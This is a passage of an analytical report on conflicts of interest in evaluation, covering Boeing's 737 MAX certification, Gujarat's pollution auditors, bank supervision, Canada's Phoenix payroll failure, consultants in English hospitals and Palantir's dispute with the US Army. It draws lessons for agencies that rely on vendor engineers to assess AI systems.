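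The FAA should have examined MCAS closely, because the software was new and could override the pilots, but several decisions kept it from doing so. In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They warned in the minutes that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, and the FAA's acting head conceded in 2019 that they should have.

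In March 2016, Boeing's MAX programme managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also failed to update its certification plans, so the FAA's oversight office learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's programme managers and technical staff did most of this, and the committee doesn't attribute the redesign or the manual request to the authorised representatives.

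The representatives mostly did not tell the FAA about the problems they knew of. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four representatives knew of this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the second concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Neither concern reached the FAA. In 2017 another representative knew that a light meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and didn't report that either.

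Some of these omissions broke no rule, because the representatives had no general duty to pass on their concerns. The MAX counts only partly against delegation, because Boeing's representatives identified both of the weaknesses that later caused the crashes, and outside inspectors might have missed them. But the information stayed inside the company, where colleagues could explain it away. The technical review concluded that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. That is plausible, but they might have missed it too. After batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA's review had missed the gap.

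Boeing disputes part of this history. Its lawyer wrote to the committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators but maintained that the company had played it down. Knowing the name would not have helped the FAA much unless it also knew about the redesign and the simulator result.

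### Pressure on the representatives, and on the FAA

A whistleblower gave the committee Boeing's November 2016 survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue. The survey suggests that many of the people acting for the FAA felt pressured by the company that employed them, at the busiest point of the certification, though it doesn't show that the pressure changed any particular finding.

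FAA managers, whom Boeing did not pay, also took the company's side, so Boeing's payroll can't explain everything that went wrong. The House committee found that these managers had overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In an internal FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff in the wider safety organisation responded, and those with grievances may have been more likely to do so. Even so, these findings fit capture of the regulator's leadership, which would have been a problem however the FAA chose its representatives. FAA offices also failed to tell one another what they knew about MCAS.

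The committee looked only at Boeing, although other manufacturers had delegated units too. Without a comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the failure came from delegation in general and how much from Boeing's management, the FAA's weak oversight or the commercial race with Airbus. According to the technical review, letting a manufacturer approve its own certification plans, as the FAA had with Boeing, did not seem to be common practice.

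### Delegation after the crashes

When Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, it kept delegation and left the representatives on the manufacturers' payroll, but it addressed the weaknesses that the MAX had exposed. The FAA now has to approve the individuals that manufacturers select. Manufacturers may not stop them from talking to the agency, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.

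The Act also required an expert panel to review delegation. In a statement on the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing. In 2022 the agency had renewed Boeing's authority for three years, although the company had asked for five, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA extends program*. The FAA (2025) renewed it for another three years from June 2025.

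Boeing waited longer to regain the task of issuing airworthiness certificates, which each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some aircraft. The FAA gave the whole task back in July 2026, saying that findings on production quality had been comparable over eight months of data, whoever issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

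Alternating between a company's staff and the regulator's is a sensible way to test delegation, because both groups judge aircraft from the same production lines. However, the FAA's announcement gives no figures. Boeing also knew that its authority depended on the outcome, so its staff had good reason to be careful during the trial. The test covered only a routine part of the work. As Airways points out, an airworthiness certificate concerns an individual aircraft and doesn't approve the design, and the problem with MCAS was in the design.

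The FAA has kept more of the work on designs. In August 2026, after almost a decade, it approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or critical areas. This is roughly the division of labour that the 2005 programme had promised. The length of the review also shows why manufacturers and regulators find delegation attractive, although technical problems with the aircraft caused some of the delay.

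### Changing who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat

The MAX history can't isolate the effect of an evaluator's pay, because so much else was going on. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) comes much closer, with a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their environmental audits.

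Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

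The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
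- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect to be checked. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

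The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, and auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations where the central fund paid them than where the plant did, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Those penalties included cutting off water or power, which the regulator had done to about one plant in ten in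 the year before the trial.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from changing the source of the auditors' pay. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately, and something else could have changed at the same time. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor who faces checks still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants choose their auditors. The trial is strong evidence for the whole package in one industry and one state, but much weaker evidence for any single part.

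### Does closeness make evaluators lenient?

Familiarity is harder to study than pay, because evaluators who know a company well usually differ from strangers in other ways too. Psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs can't be impartial even if they try. The usual remedy is to rotate evaluators. When Congress debated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on company accounts, three former heads of the US financial markets regulator testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

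Gujarat's old system already limited auditors to three years with a plant, and its audits were still unreliable. This shows that replacing the auditor isn't enough when the next one also needs the plant's business. The trial can't show whether the limit helped, because it applied to every plant, and reporting might have been worse without it. The trial's random assignment probably also broke up some long relationships between plants and auditors, which may account for part of its effect.

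US bank supervision allows a cleaner comparison between evaluators. Many state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the law makes the two alternate at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank. The supervisors apply the same rules, and neither they nor the bank chooses whose turn it is, so differences between banks can't explain a consistent gap in the ratings.

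The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The state supervisors' leniency seems to have been a mistake in many cases, because banks whose state supervisors were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

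Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a later job at a bank. The study doesn't isolate the effect of supervisors' closeness to their local banks. A state supervisor might spare a bank because a downgrade could reduce lending in the area, rather than because they like its managers, and an understaffed supervisor may miss problems. The rotation is convincing evidence that the choice of evaluator affects the rating, but the reasons are less certain.

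In comments on an early draft, CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors, objected to some of the data and to who had analysed it. Two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time, and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. The researchers therefore had a tie to one side, though that doesn't make their result wrong.

Another study of banks, *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021), points the other way. It examined banks after a US regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised took more risk than similar banks in the same place at the same time. They paid out cash, borrowed more and lent more. The distance between supervisor and bank was part of the reason, which suggests that being nearby had helped supervisors see or restrain what the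 banks were doing.

This study doesn't isolate the effect of personal familiarity either, since closing an office can disrupt supervision in several ways. But it gives a reason not to treat distance alone as a safeguard. Local supervisors may be more lenient than distant ones and still be worth having, if what they learn by being nearby matters more than their leniency.

### What carries over to vendor engineers

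Boeing's representatives are the closest match to an embedded vendor engineer, because they also drew a salary from the company whose product was under review. They formally acted for the regulator, and the FAA could remove them, although it rarely did and one case took more than three years. An embedded engineer's position is worse in one respect, because she owes the agency only what her employer's contract promises. If people who represented the regulator kept serious doubts inside the company, an engineer without that role probably will too, unless the contract requires her to report them.

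A representative's finding counted as the FAA's own, whereas an embedded engineer's opinion has no legal force until an official relies on it. Suppose the contracting officer at the benefits agency that wants AI to summarise medical files accepts the system because the supplier's engineer measured an error rate of one in 300. The agency has then delegated the finding in practice, without the protections that aviation had even before the crashes, such as a list of who may make findings, a record of which tasks the agency has handed over, and an office to check them.

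The MAX case also suggests that such an agency needs to make sure it hears about the faults an embedded engineer notices. Boeing's representatives noticed the problems with MCAS, and a capable engineer on site will probably notice the AI system's faults too, perhaps before anyone else. A fault log that only the supplier can read would repeat the arrangement at Boeing, as would a rule that all the engineer's technical concerns go through the supplier's account manager.

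The Gujarat trial provides the best evidence of cause and effect, but its setting is further from AI procurement. Its auditors were outside firms selling a cheap service, while an embedded engineer may be measuring a product on which her employer's whole contract depends. Her temptation to misreport is probably stronger, though a large supplier also has more to lose if someone exposes a false result. The trial's methods are easy to adapt. The benefits agency could choose its own tester, pay enough for proper work, and have someone else re-mark a random fifth of the summaries. The agency can keep the original files and outputs, which makes AI easier to recheck than factory smoke that disperses within minutes. However, the results may be harder to judge against a standard, because a pollution limit is a number and two doctors may disagree about whether a missing diagnosis matters.

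Honest measurements also need consequences to change a firm's behavior. Gujarat's plants cut pollution where they expected the regulator to punish them, but barely changed otherwise. An agency that learns the true error rate but can't delay acceptance or withhold payment should expect a similarly weak response from its supplier.

The banking studies apply less to the vendor's engineer than to the officials who work beside her. Like bank supervisors, these officials are publicly employed but work closely with a company. If the agency moved them away from the engineer, the knowledge it lost could outweigh the detachment it gained. Alternating evaluators might work better. If the vendor's engineer scored the summaries one month and an agency tester the next, on files drawn at random from the same pool, a persistent gap between the error rates they reported would show how far the agency could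 rely on the engineer's figures.

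## IT suppliers and consultants in civil government: Canada's Phoenix pay system

Officials can undermine an evaluation without any help from a supplier, as Canada's federal government largely did with Phoenix, a payroll system that it launched in 2016 and that soon paid tens of thousands of its employees wrongly. IBM built Phoenix from another company's software. The IBM team reported to the government's project director alongside the department's own staff, and so did much the same work as embedded vendor engineers. The fullest account is the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), which calls the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". The auditors mainly blame three senior officials and hardly criticise IBM.

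### A system cut to fit its budget

In 2009 the government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, ran two projects. One moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and the other replaced the software. The government expected to save about $70 million a year (sums for Phoenix are in Canadian dollars), largely by employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct mistakes.

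The department chose PeopleSoft, a commercial package owned by Oracle, and wrote very detailed requirements. In June 2011, IBM won a public competition for the contract to adapt and install the package. Goss Gilroy, a consultancy the government hired in 2017 to draw lessons from the project, thought officials had specified too much too early. The firm's Jim Alexander told the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance (2018) that officials "presumed they knew what the solution would be" and should have asked experienced companies for ideas first. This supports bringing suppliers in sooner. But the officials also neglected knowledge the government already had. They never showed other departments a complete list of the planned functions, although those departments had processed complicated pay for decades.

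In spring 2012, after the planning phase, IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and implement. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves such spending, had allowed $155 million. The department had reason to check the estimate, because IBM stood to earn more from a larger budget. But the department didn't consider asking for more money, and the three executives in charge instead worked with IBM to shrink the project. They removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions, including processing retroactive pay, and dropped some testing. They assigned fewer people to the work and cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two, but did not recalculate the savings they had promised.

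Officials resisted IBM on some requirements. Beth Bell, an IBM vice-president, gave senators the example of a bonus for French-speaking employees in French-speaking jobs. PeopleSoft could pay it from an employee's first day, but the government paid it only after five days in the job. IBM suggested changing the rule, but the government had IBM rewrite the software instead. By IBM's count, the government issued more than 1,500 change orders over the project. One worry about embedded engineers is that the supplier will nudge its customer towards whatever its product already does, but in this case the government might have done better to agree.

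### Testing and the cancelled pilot

The department identified 984 functions that pay advisers needed at launch. The auditors checked 111 of them and found that 30 weren't in the system when departments started using it. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed the department's tests, and nobody had retested them. The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole. It asked only six departments and agencies to join the final tests by pay advisers, and it did not complete those tests. Four of the six told the auditors that the criteria for passing were unclear and that testers recorded results inconsistently.

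In July 2016, a project executive described the testing more favourably to a parliamentary committee, saying that the testing phase had lasted 15 months and that "all departments joined us" (openparliament.ca, 2016). Earlier rounds may well have involved more departments than the final one, but a long testing phase is of little use if the functions that fail go into service anyway.

The department had planned to pilot Phoenix with one department, Natural Resources Canada, in July 2015. The pilot would have shown how Phoenix worked in a real setting while the old system continued to pay people. In June the executives cancelled it because Phoenix had major defects and they couldn't reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Defects serious enough to prevent a pilot were themselves a bad test result. The launch slipped from October 2015 to February 2016 anyway, and the department still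 didn't run a pilot.

### Two outside reviews

Two consultancies reported about two weeks apart on whether the government was ready for Phoenix. S.i. Systems, hired by the department, reported on 27 January 2016 that Phoenix was ready to launch on schedule. The executives running the project had authority over the reviewers, helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers recorded serious concerns about security, future upgrades and the lack of tested contingency plans, but these didn't change their conclusion.

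The Treasury Board Secretariat, a separate body, hired the IT consultancy Gartner in December 2015 because departments were worried about Phoenix. On 11 February 2016, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time because nobody had fully tested it. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay, and running the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The Phoenix executives had ignored an invitation to take part in Gartner's work until late January, and they launched the system without considering the recommendations.

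The government paid both consultancies, but the project's executives controlled only the more favourable review. S.i. Systems looked at the pay system and Gartner at the departments that would use it. This difference could explain some of their disagreement, but not why S.i. Systems reached a conclusion that its own findings contradicted. Gartner's independence made its report more useful, but Gartner could only advise, whereas the Coast Guard official who checked Deepwater's classified systems could refuse permission to use them.

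Gartner's advice did not reach the department's deputy minister, its most senior civil servant. He received information about the project only through the three executives, who led most of its committees or supervised the people who did. The department had planned four internal audits of Phoenix but carried out none. In late January, 14 departments and agencies reported significant concerns, including incomplete and unsuccessful testing. The department's representatives, including the executives, then assured a meeting of more than 30 senior officials that the department had either resolved the problems or had procedures to deal with them.

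On 18 February the executives told the deputy minister that everything was ready, and they didn't mention Gartner's warnings. Phoenix went live six days later in 34 departments and agencies, and in the other 67 in April. The auditors found no record of a decision to launch and concluded that the executives had in effect made that decision themselves. The auditors also expected to find a formal sign-off from the system's owner but couldn't, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

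### IBM's advice to wait

IBM told the government to delay the launch. The most detailed account of this is IBM's own testimony to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance (2018). In July and August 2015, the company began saying that October was too early and proposed July or August 2016 instead. Officials replied that Phoenix had to be fully running by April because they had already given the pay advisers notice. IBM then offered to deliver a smaller version by that date. The two sides agreed on what it would include in the last week of December, and the government decided what to leave for later.

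IBM was also testing the transfer of employees' records from the old system. Bernie Semenjuk, who led the company's work from mid-2015, said the government never supplied completely clean data in 13 trial runs. IBM reported the errors that remained at the end, and officials decided to correct them in the new system. Bell said IBM stopped receiving reports on the rest of the project after late January 2016, and that an executive told the company to "Stick to what you're responsible for". The company took its concerns to the project's leaders. Semenjuk said it went no higher, though Bell recalled meetings with one other official that January.

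IBM had an obvious interest in telling this story two years after the failure, and the government's account differed in part. Marie Lemay, the deputy minister by then, told MPs in June 2018 that the first delay had followed discussions with IBM and others, but that she understood IBM had agreed with the workarounds proposed for February (openparliament.ca, 2018). Both accounts could be accurate. IBM seems to have wanted more time in the summer and then accepted a smaller launch in the winter, so its advice may have been less firm just before the launch, when it mattered most.

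The contract may have encouraged this. IBM had to report on whether the system was ready to go live, but it couldn't complete the report or collect the fee for it until after the launch. Semenjuk denied that the fee influenced IBM's decision to go ahead and couldn't say how large it was. Even so, a company assessing whether a system is ready shouldn't have to wait for the launch to be paid. The arrangement is a small example of impaired objectivity, though nobody has shown that it changed what IBM reported.

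The auditors have not cleared IBM either. They examined nine federal organisations and read the emails of ten senior executives in the department, but IBM said they had never asked it for information, according to Global News' *Bureaucrats working under Harper and Trudeau rejected IBM's advice to delay Phoenix* (2018). Goss Gilroy did speak to private firms, and Alexander said that IBM had done almost exactly what the government specified. His team was looking for lessons and deliberately avoided blaming anyone. Lemay told MPs in 2017 that the government had managed the project and was responsible for it. She became deputy minister only in April 2016, so she wasn't defending her own decision.

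On this evidence, Phoenix counts against the simple view that suppliers inside an agency weaken its evaluation. IBM gave the department an unwelcome cost estimate and later unwelcome advice about timing, and officials rejected both. IBM did help them reduce the system's scope, and it stayed on when they shut it out of the wider project. But officials controlled the testing and withheld the results from the one person who could have overruled them. A candid vendor engineer at the benefits agency buying AI summaries would face the same difficulty if she could report faults only to the manager whose deadline they threatened.

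### The loss of the pay advisers

Officials said they couldn't wait for a better system because the pay advisers were leaving, but the government had set that deadline itself by planning to eliminate about 1,200 pay adviser positions across departments and agencies. It created 550 positions at Miramichi, New Brunswick, of which 460 were for pay advisers, but many of the experienced advisers did not move there. Before the change, each adviser had handled an average of 184 employees' files. The department expected each adviser at the new centre to handle 200, and 400 once Phoenix was working, but by July 2015 it knew they were handling only about 150. The centre could therefore handle about 69,000 of the 92,000 files it held, yet the executives went ahead with plans to send it another 92,000.

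The government had misunderstood what the pay advisers did. Sandy Moir of Goss Gilroy told senators that advisers had been changing the old pay system by hand "every moment of every day" to keep employees' pay correct, which was partly why the system seemed to work by itself. The advisers were also the people most likely to notice errors in Phoenix, so when the government dispersed them, it lost much of its ability to judge the new system as well as to repair it.

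In a statement on openparliament.ca, Lemay said the net loss of 700 compensation positions had deprived the government of "critical capacity and expertise". She listed this as one cause alongside the missing functions and poor testing. PIPSC, a union of public service professionals, considers it the main cause. The union believes Phoenix failed because the government cut its own expertise before the system was ready, according to GPA's *\[Canada\] Report into Phoenix payroll disaster ten years on*. A union has its own reasons to oppose job cuts, but PIPSC largely agrees with the employer on this point.

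An earlier failure in Australia suggests what difference the advisers might have made in Canada. In March 2010 Queensland's health department, also with IBM as its contractor, launched a payroll system in a single step without a pilot. It had kept its payroll staff and added about 100 more, but many employees were still paid wrongly. However, Michael Walsh, who led the repair, told the Canadian senators that his team had stopped the problems from growing after about four months. Queensland had only 78,000 employees to pay and far fewer pay rules than Canada, and it expanded its payroll staff to 900, so keeping its advisers doesn't fully explain that result.

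In Canada, the share of employees with a mistake in their pay rose from about 30% on 6 April 2016 to about 51% on 19 April 2017. By June 2017, outstanding overpayments and underpayments totalled more than $520 million. A Senate committee estimated in 2018 that Phoenix would cost $2.2 billion, according to IT World Canada's *Phoenix failure will cost government $2.2 billion*. By June 2018, the government had increased its compensation staff from 550 to more than 1,600.

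The government also still needed IBM. ITPro's *Phoenix Pay* reports that the government paid the company $106 million in 2022 to extend its contract. This looks like lock-in, since the government could hardly stop paying its employees while it looked for another supplier. But the government had increased its own dependence by giving up people who understood its pay, and nothing in the record suggests that IBM asked it to do so.

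Phoenix is still running, and in March 2026 the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported on the plan to replace it with a system called Dayforce, at an estimated cost of $4.2 billion. She told MPs that more than 233,000 pay transactions remained unresolved in September 2025, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026). The department said that pay was now 98.6% accurate on average. This time it plans to test the new system with three departments and run the old one alongside it for a period. In January 2026, however, it cut three years from the schedule, partly to avoid the cost of running both. Progress in simplifying the pay rules has been slow, so the department is again customising the software to fit them, at almost $4 million a year.

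### Consultants in English hospitals

Phoenix is a single case, but *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, covers nearly all the acute hospital trusts in England, the public bodies that run general hospitals. The study used four years of accounts, from 2009/10 to 2012/13, for between 120 and 128 trusts a year. The trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year each on management consultants, and all but five used them.

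The main measure of efficiency was an index comparing what each trust spent on its mix of treatments with the national average for the same mix. A trust at 110 had costs 10% above average. As a check, the researchers also used total spending per hospital bed. They allowed for other influences on cost, including a trust's size, location, teaching status and number of sites, and for its efficiency the year before.

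Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient by both measures. Each extra £100,000 was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the index, or about £880 in total costs. For a trust with average consultancy spending, the added costs come to about £10,600 a year on top of the fees. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because the average trust spent more than £300 million a year, and 0.1% of that would be closer to £300,000 than to £880. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a link between consultancy spending and inefficiency than of the amount of money involved. Some trusts became more efficient, though Warwick Business School, where one of the researchers works, describes them as exceptions.

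Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether inefficient trusts hired more consultants. They found that inefficiency didn't predict spending on consultants, whereas one year's spending did predict inefficiency in the next. This makes it less likely that inefficiency led to the spending, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For instance, a complicated building deal might lead a trust to hire advisers and also raise its costs. The researchers argue that they probably missed little, because their model explains almost all the variation in the index. But hospital costs change slowly, so a model that includes last year's costs will fit closely even if it omits something important.

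Critics also accuse consultants of creating demand for more consultancy. The hospital study cites this argument as one possible explanation for its results but doesn't test whether one project leads to another. It measures annual spending, which can't distinguish a trust that keeps rehiring the same firm from one that buys unrelated advice each year. IBM's long stay on Phoenix illustrates how repeat business can follow from a failed project, but one contract isn't enough to show how common this is.

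The Management Consultancies Association, which represents British firms, has claimed that clients get an average of £6 back for every £1 they spend on fees. That figure relies mainly on the opinions of clients, who have some reason to defend their choice of consultant. Supporters also argue that consultants supply scarce skills without the cost of permanent staff, which could matter in a health service with relatively few managers. When the industry criticised the hospital study, Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi replied that some of the objections were misdirected but agreed that their research had limitations.

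The study applies only loosely to vendor engineers. It counted spending on advice about strategy, management and operations separately from outsourcing. It did not measure how well trusts tested what they bought or whether their own staff lost skills. The accounts would look the same whether a trust became less efficient because the advice was bad or because its managers ignored good advice.

Audits of consultancy spending are similarly hard to interpret. *Calls for municipal consultants to be penalised for poor work* (Matlala, 2026) reports that in 2026 South Africa's auditor-general criticised municipalities in Limpopo province for poor financial reporting even though they had spent R235 million on consultants. The consultants may have done poor work or given local staff no chance to learn. But municipalities without capable finance staff would also be the most likely to hire consultants,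 so the skills may have been missing before the consultants arrived.

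## Palantir's field engineers and the US Army's intelligence system

Phoenix's managers ignored their supplier's advice to delay the system. The US Army's intelligence staff also resisted an outside supplier, Palantir, in a dispute that began in 2009. Many soldiers preferred Palantir's software to the Army's own. Palantir's field representatives demonstrated and supported the software at bases in war zones, doing much the same job as embedded vendor engineers. They had an interest in a sale, but their work also produced evidence about the Army's system that officials in Washington lacked and didn't welcome.

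The Army's intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), drew on drones, intercepted calls, informants and hundreds of other sources so that analysts could tell commanders where the enemy was and what it might do next. Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and other large contractors had been developing it since 2001, and the Army's intelligence staff, G-2, oversaw the programme.

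### How Palantir reached the troops

Palantir first sought a formal test of its software, which the Army agreed to conduct at a military intelligence laboratory in 2009, then cancelled. *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (Horn, 2016), a ruling on the company's later lawsuit, quotes the cancellation email, which advised Palantir to work with Northrop Grumman, the lead systems integrator for the mobile version of DCGS-A. This would have made Palantir's entry depend on a company with a stake in the existing design. A senior G-2 official later testified that she saw no reason why Palantir couldn't have both taken the test and worked with Northrop Grumman.

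Palantir then bypassed the Pentagon's buyers. Brill (2017), in *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement*, describes how lobbyists advised the company to make small sales directly to combat units. A special forces unit in Iraq bought the first licences in 2009, for less than $100,000 by Palantir's account. By the end of 2010, more than three dozen special forces and Marine units had the software. Brill's account favours Palantir, and he is a friend of David Boies, whose law firm represented the company.

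In November 2011, roadside bombs killed four soldiers from one brigade near Kandahar within five days. According to The New Republic's *Boondoggle Goes Boom*, an intelligence analyst there wrote to several software companies for help, and Palantir sent a representative who was already in Afghanistan. The analysts had spent about a day and a half trying to make a map with DCGS-A, the Army's intelligence system. The representative took three hours to produce what the analyst called ten times more information, including a pattern in how insurgents moved across the district. The 82nd Airborne Division asked for Palantir, at a cost of $2.5 million. The Army refused and sent more DCGS-A equipment and staff instead, but relented after Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman and former Marine, appealed to General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff.

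Commanders sent 28 urgent requests for Palantir over four years. Army officials implied in internal documents that contractors had "ghost written" such requests (The Washington Times, 2012). Brill accepts that Palantir's salesmen often prompted them. But a prompted request can still be accurate, and commanders had little to gain from asking for software that didn't work. Palantir's lobbyists also passed soldiers' complaints to congressional staff, so some of the pressure on the Army came from the company's Washington operation rather than its field staff.

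### What official testers found

Soldiers complained that DCGS-A crashed and was hard to use, and the Army's own testers soon agreed. The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), which is independent of the offices that buy equipment, tested the system in May and June 2012. Its commander, Major General Genaro Dellarocco, told Odierno that servers failed every 5.5 hours and that workstation operators had a failure every 10.8 hours of use. He expected the system to be less reliable in combat, which would be much more demanding than the test.

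That November, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the services' testing, judged DCGS-A not effective, not suitable and not able to survive a cyberattack. The Army removed the top-secret part of the system and fixed the critical security faults. DOT&E advised that the reduced version would be at least as good as what troops already had, and the Pentagon then approved full deployment (DOT&E, 2013).

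ATEC had tested DCGS-A earlier, in 2011, in a laboratory that didn't represent field conditions, and DOT&E (2012) considered the system mature enough to enter production. The soldiers' complaints were therefore a better guide to the system's faults than this test, but the later, more realistic official test found the same faults without Palantir's help.

### The report that the Army replaced

In February 2012, after the 82nd Airborne's request, Odierno ordered ATEC to assess Palantir. In March, ATEC's staff questioned 57 soldiers who used the software, along with 43 supervisors. Brill reports that 96% of users called it effective and easy to use. Brigadier General Laura Richardson, who ran ATEC's operational test command, signed the report on 25 April. Copies went to officers in Afghanistan and to two of Palantir's field representatives.

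A month later, ATEC replaced the April report. The new version left out a passage on how Palantir let soldiers search several databases at once, including a British one. It also dropped recommendations to install more Palantir servers in Afghanistan and to train intelligence analysts in the software. A supervisor's complaint that DCGS-A was "overcomplicated" moved from the recommendations to a list of comments at the back, according to The Washington Times, which first reported the story. Recipients in Afghanistan then received a memo with instructions to destroy the April version.

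Dellarocco decided on 2 May to revise the report, after talking to Lieutenant General Mary Legere, the head of G-2. On 12 May Lynn Schnurr, G-2's chief information officer, emailed a senior ATEC officer to complain about the recommendation on servers. The Washington Times reported that ATEC's executive officer wrote the next day that he was rescinding the report and would send Schnurr the new draft.

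Odierno had Lieutenant General William Grisoli investigate, and Grisoli cleared everyone involved. He concluded that ATEC's leaders had acted because the recommendations went beyond what a battlefield survey should offer, and that the order to destroy the old version was meant only to avoid confusion. He found that nobody in G-2 had asked for the change or applied improper pressure. But he thought G-2's staff were "a little defensive" about DCGS-A, and found that some had become less objective when briefing senior leaders. Legere swore that the only recommendation that had concerned her was one for 40 hours of Palantir training, and that ATEC was free to ignore her.

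Grisoli's explanation fits the deleted recommendations better than it fits the deleted passage on searching databases, which described what the software could do. Brill also quotes an email telling the colonel who had drafted the report that there was "a sensitive issue with the G-2" over systems that units had bought outside the normal process. Hunter rejected the inquiry's conclusion. Auditors often let an agency comment on a draft, but ATEC had already signed and circulated this report when the staff responsible for the competing system objected.

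If anyone weakened this evaluation, it was Army officials, not a vendor's engineers. The New Republic reports that Schnurr later took a job at General Dynamics, a DCGS-A contractor, but nobody has shown that the prospect of such a job influenced her.

### Cost, data sharing and interoperability

The Army had serious reasons to be cautious about Palantir. Brigadier General Harold Greene, an acquisition official, said that DCGS-A handled the whole process from tasking sensors to distributing intelligence, while Palantir did a small part, mainly analysing links between people and events. The Kandahar analyst disagreed, telling The New Republic that Palantir's link analysis was nothing special and that its real strength was connecting data from different places.

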